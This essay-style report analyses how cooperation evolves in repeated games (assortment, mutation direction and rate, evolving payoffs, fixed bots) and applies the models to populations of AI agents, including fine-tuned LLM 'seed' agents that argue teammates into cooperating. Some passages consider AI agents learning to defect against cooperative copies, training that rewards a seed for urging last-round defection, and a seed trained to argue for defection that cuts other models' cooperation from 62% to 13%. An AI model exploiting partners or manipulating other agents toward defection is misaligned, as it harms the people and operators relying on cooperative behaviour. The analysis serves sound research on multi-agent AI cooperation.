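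*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) simulated repeated games in which any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out could appear as a mutant. With random matching, repetition alone did not produce much cooperation. Indirect invasions kept the population moving between cooperation and defection, and it spent substantially more time defecting. When the simulations included a small amount of assortment, selection favoured high levels of cooperation, sustained by conditional strategies.

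Let α be the index of assortativity, so that an agent meets its own type with probability α and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Take the running example at δ = 0.9, with a population that plays only ALLC and TFT, and let y be the share of ALLC. The residents earn 3. A rare ALLD player earns only 1 when it meets another defector, so its average payoff is

α × 1 + (1 − α)(1.3 + 2.7y).

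Defectors can invade when this exceeds 3. The limit on y rises from 63% under random matching to 71% with α = 0.1 and 81% with α = 0.2. Once α reaches one third, defectors cannot invade even a population of pure ALLC, just as in the one-round game.

A small amount of assortment therefore does little to keep defectors out, but it does much more to end periods of defection. A lone TFT player among defectors earns 3α + 0.9(1 − α), which is more than the defectors' 1 when α exceeds 4.8%. In a single-round game, α would have to exceed one third. Repetition lowers the threshold because a TFT player loses to a defector only in the first round of each match, so a few matches with other TFT players make up for the loss.

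The strength of this effect depends on population size. Among 20 agents, adding 5% assortment to the rare-mutation calculation for ALLC, ALLD and TFT raises cooperation only from 76% to 81% of the time. Among 2,000 agents, it raises the proportion of time spent at TFT from 8% to 98%, because TFT no longer depends on chance to become common enough to earn more than ALLD.

Too much repetition can also reduce cooperation when assortment is already high, because reciprocity can protect defectors too, according to the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). Suppose α = 0.4. In a single round, a few cooperators could invade a population of defectors, since they would earn 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the defectors 1. In the repeated game, the residents might instead cooperate in every other round and defect forever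 against anyone who breaks the pattern. They would earn about 2.05 each and a rare ALLC player only 1.38, so ALLC could not spread, even though everyone would earn 3 if they all played it.

*Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes structural assortment, which comes from the environment, from selective assortment, in which players choose their partners. Putting copies of one model on the same task could create structural assortment, but whether this protects cooperation depends on how the copies change. If a developer updates all the copies together, a change towards defection makes them defect against one another and earn less. If each copy trains separately, one that learns to defect still meets cooperative copies and can exploit them.

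Dividing a population into groups can also reduce cooperation. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, modelled agents that play only within their own group and usually imitate group members, but occasionally imitate outsiders. Compared with an undivided population of the same size, the groups cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was small and less when it was large. Cooperative groups earn more, so outsiders copy their members. But small groups, like very small populations, also favour strategies for beating the partner.

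### Which strategies can appear next

Assortment affects how well a strategy does once it appears. Exploration, which evolutionary models represent as mutation, affects which strategies appear. Most models let any strategy mutate into any other. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) compared this with a rule that lets a mutation change only one of a strategy's three choices: its opening move, its answer to cooperation or its answer to defection. The paper studied the same eight strategies as in the calculation of time shares. Under the one-change rule, TFT was the most common strategy in a much smaller range of conditions, and ALLD overtook it at a much lower strength of selection.

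In the running example, with 20 agents and rare mutations, limiting each mutation to one choice reduces cooperation from about 71% to 43%, below the 50% expected without selection. TFT's share of the time falls from 67% to 37%, and ALLD's rises from 19% to 48%.

Defection lasts longer because ALLD and TFT differ in two choices, so no single mutation turns one into the other. A TFT mutant would have a 14% chance of taking over a population of defectors, but it can no longer appear there. The population must first move to suspicious TFT, which is neutral among defectors and has a 5% chance of taking over, or to a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which has a 1.3% chance. ALLC gets little protection because, although it cannot mutate directly into ALLD, one mutation can turn it into a strategy that answers cooperation with defection, which has a 65% chance of replacing it.

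Mutations may also go in one direction more often than the other. If there are only two strategies, A and B, and mutations are rare, A is more common in the long run when

μ(B→A) × ρ(A) > μ(A→B) × ρ(B),

where μ is the probability of each mutation and ρ the fixation probability. García and Traulsen point out that a large enough bias can reverse any disadvantage in the game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. A small bias is enough in a close contest. In the experiment with Gemma personas, a benevolent mutant was only about 1.7 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. Neutral agents would therefore become the more common type if users rewrote benevolent prompts as neutral ones twice as often as the reverse.

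For AI agents, mutation corresponds to whatever produces new variants. Small weight updates resemble one-choice mutations because they usually produce an agent much like the previous one, although they can alter several responses at once. A new prompt or a different model can replace a defector with a strong reciprocator in one step. If the evolutionary model applies to AI agents, a group that has stopped cooperating should recover more easily when its operator introduces entirely new strategies than when its agents only adjust their existing ones.

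### How often new strategies appear

The rate of mutation matters as well as its direction. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) found in simulations that frequent mutation can greatly increase cooperation. The agents played a repeated donation game with strategies defined by reciprocity and forgiveness, like those of Wolfe and Plotkin's learners. At each update, an agent either adopted a random new strategy, with probability u, or considered copying another agent.

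With very rare mutations, the agents cooperated little when the cost was more than half the benefit. At a mutation rate of 1%, they often cooperated even then, especially in populations of 50 or more. With 100 agents, the best mutation rates were between 1% and 3%, or between 3% and 5% if strategies could respond to both players' last moves. Somewhere above 10%, cooperation fell close to zero, and it rose to 50% only as the mutation rate approached 100%, when every agent chose at random.

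Tkadlec and colleagues explain why frequent mutation helps using a smaller model containing ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives 10% of defections, with the cost of cooperating set at 70% of the benefit. When u was 0.4% or less, nearly all 100 agents played ALLD nearly all the time. Between about 2.5% and 6%, most played GTFT and the cooperation rate was around 90%. Frequent mutation kept introducing GTFT players among the defectors, which made them more likely to reach the number at which cooperating earns more than defecting. It also kept introducing defectors once GTFT was established, so GTFT earned strictly more than ALLC, which could no longer spread by neutral drift.

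Even a few defectors make drift from TFT to ALLC noticeably less likely. In the running example, TFT earns 0.9 against ALLD and ALLC earns 0, so if defectors make up 2% of the population, TFT earns 0.018 more per round than ALLC. In a population of 100, with fitness equal to exp(payoff) and the share of defectors held at 2%, this advantage lowers a single ALLC mutant's chance of replacing TFT from 1% to about 0.4%.

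The closest equivalent in training would be to keep adding a few new or uncooperative partners to the pool, so that retaliating remains advantageous. This fits Weis and colleagues' finding that agents learned to cooperate when their training included random fixed strategies. Adding noise to an agent's own moves is a different intervention, because it makes cooperative partners look like defectors. Tkadlec and colleagues' mutants were random strategies, not only defectors, so the best mutation rate in their model doesn't show how many defectors a training pool should contain.

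### When the payoffs change too

All of this assumes that the game stays the same. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let each player's payoffs mutate along with its strategy. Their donation game started with a benefit b = 3 and a cost c = 1. A mutation that raised the benefit a player received from its partner's cooperation also raised the player's own cost of cooperating, keeping b equal to 1.25c + 1.75. The population of 100 mostly cooperated when only strategies could change, but once payoffs could change too, the benefit and the cost both rose and defection took over.

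Cooperation causes its own collapse in this model. In a cooperative population, a player whose cost rises by 1 gains 1.25 in benefit, so selection favours the change. But the cost rises by a larger proportion than the benefit, which raises the cost-to-benefit ratio, and this ratio determines whether reciprocity can hold off defectors. Stewart and Plotkin's conditions for robustness under strong selection imply that GTFT can forgive at most a fraction 1 − c/b of defections.

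| Cost c | Benefit b | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cost-to-benefit ratio | Most forgiveness that is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 63% | 38% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 70% | 30% |

An agent that forgives half of all defections becomes exploitable once its cost passes 2.33, even though it then earns more than ever from cooperative partners. The average payoff in the simulated populations often fell while the reward for mutual cooperation was still growing.

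The collapse depends on how benefits and costs are linked. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit and left the cost unchanged. Cooperation became more common when costs rose faster than benefits in absolute terms, because selection then favoured players with lower stakes. In another version, players could evolve to recover part of the benefit they lost when a partner defected. This turned the game into a snowdrift game, and most of the population came to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

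AI agents do not inherit payoffs, but operators choose which tasks to give them. An operator that rewards good cooperation with larger joint projects could reproduce this pattern if the agents' costs grew proportionally faster than the benefits. In the table, the cost rises tenfold while the benefit rises less than fivefold. Reciprocity that was strong enough for the first projects may be too weak for the later ones.

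### Agents that never adapt

Another way to support cooperation is to add agents whose behaviour stays fixed. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, modelled a network of ordinary individuals and bots that never change their behaviour. The ordinary individuals either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours, and tend to copy neighbours that earn more. A TFT-like bot gives a cooperative neighbour the payoff of mutual cooperation and a defecting one the payoff of mutual defection. A neutral bot gives every neighbour zero.

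In a donation game where everyone has k neighbours and selection is weak, cooperators make up more than half of the ordinary individuals in the long run if the share of TFT-like bots exceeds

((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and a cost-to-benefit ratio of one third, this is 11%. Neutral bots can also help, because they separate cooperators from defectors, but their share would have to exceed 33%.

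In simulations with 800 nodes, four neighbours each and a ratio of 29%, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. With too few bots, defectors could still exploit cooperators, while too many broke up clusters of cooperators and blocked the paths by which cooperation could spread. The exact optimum may not apply to AI agents that retaliate, because the ordinary individuals in the model cannot treat one neighbour differently from another.

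If agents meet at random and can reciprocate, the running example's thresholds of 5.6% and 63% indicate how many fixed TFT agents would be needed. If 6% of agents always play TFT and the others can copy them, defection is no longer stable. To prevent defectors from invading however far the other agents drifted towards ALLC, at least 37% of agents would have to be fixed TFT players.

### One trained agent in a team

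Language models can also influence one another by argument. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two teams of five choose whether to cooperate with each other in each of ten rounds. Team members speak in turn and then vote. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative reasoning and arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, and placed this "seed" agent with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. In scenarios not included in the training, one seed raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and five seeds raised it to 95.6%.

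Most of the seed's effect came from its arguments. When it could state its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%. Fine-tuning on general reasoning had little effect, and a team of five agents trained that way cooperated 31% of the time.

Some of the cooperation lasted after the seeds were removed. Once teams were cooperating reliably, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that started with one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that started with three. The remaining agents' weights had not changed, and they still saw the previous round's result, so they may have been continuing a visible pattern more than following a norm they had adopted.

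Seeds had much less influence when agents met in pairs. In a simulated world where 100 agents had to trade to survive, unmodified agents with neutral prompts completed 34.8% of their trades with one another when there were no seeds, 30.2% when seeds made up 40% of the population and 38.2% when they made up half. A seed can persuade four others at once in a team but only one in a pair. Many neutral agents had also become distrustful before they met enough cooperative partners.

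### What would happen if the fixed agents were updated

Neither study updated its fixed cooperators, and there is reason to expect that self-interested updating would weaken them in both cases. Suppose an operator replaced the bots in Fu and colleagues' network according to their earnings, using the running example's payoffs in a long game. A TFT-like bot would earn 3 from each cooperator or fellow bot and 1 from each defector. A defector in the same position would earn 4 from each cooperator and 1 from everyone else. Compared with the bot, the defector would gain 1 for each neighbouring cooperator and lose 2 for each neighbouring bot, so it would earn more whenever cooperators outnumbered bots by more than two to one. The bots would therefore be easiest to displace where they had spread unconditional cooperation the most.

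The seeds would face a similar problem. In their game, each team gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection, while a team that defects alone gets 6 and the other team gets −6. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much. Against a team that always cooperates, a team scores 75 by cooperating throughout, but 105 if it defects only in the last round, when the other team can no longer respond. Further training on the team's own score would therefore reward a seed for arguing that its team should defect in the last round.

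Defecting could also raise a team's score earlier in the game. Hsing and colleagues removed examples of retaliatory reasoning from the seeds' training data, so the seeds learned to argue for cooperation whatever the other team had done. If two teams of seeds continued training on their own scores, each would probably learn that the other keeps cooperating after a defection. Seeds trained to retaliate might be more likely to stay cooperative through this training, but they could also lead their teams into lasting conflict after a misunderstanding.

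Freezing the seeds would avoid these pressures for as long as their operator was willing to keep agents that could earn more by defecting. If the operator updated them and they learned to defect, they could lead other agents to defect too. Hsing and colleagues used the same method to train a seed that argued for defection, and when they placed it among unmodified Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.
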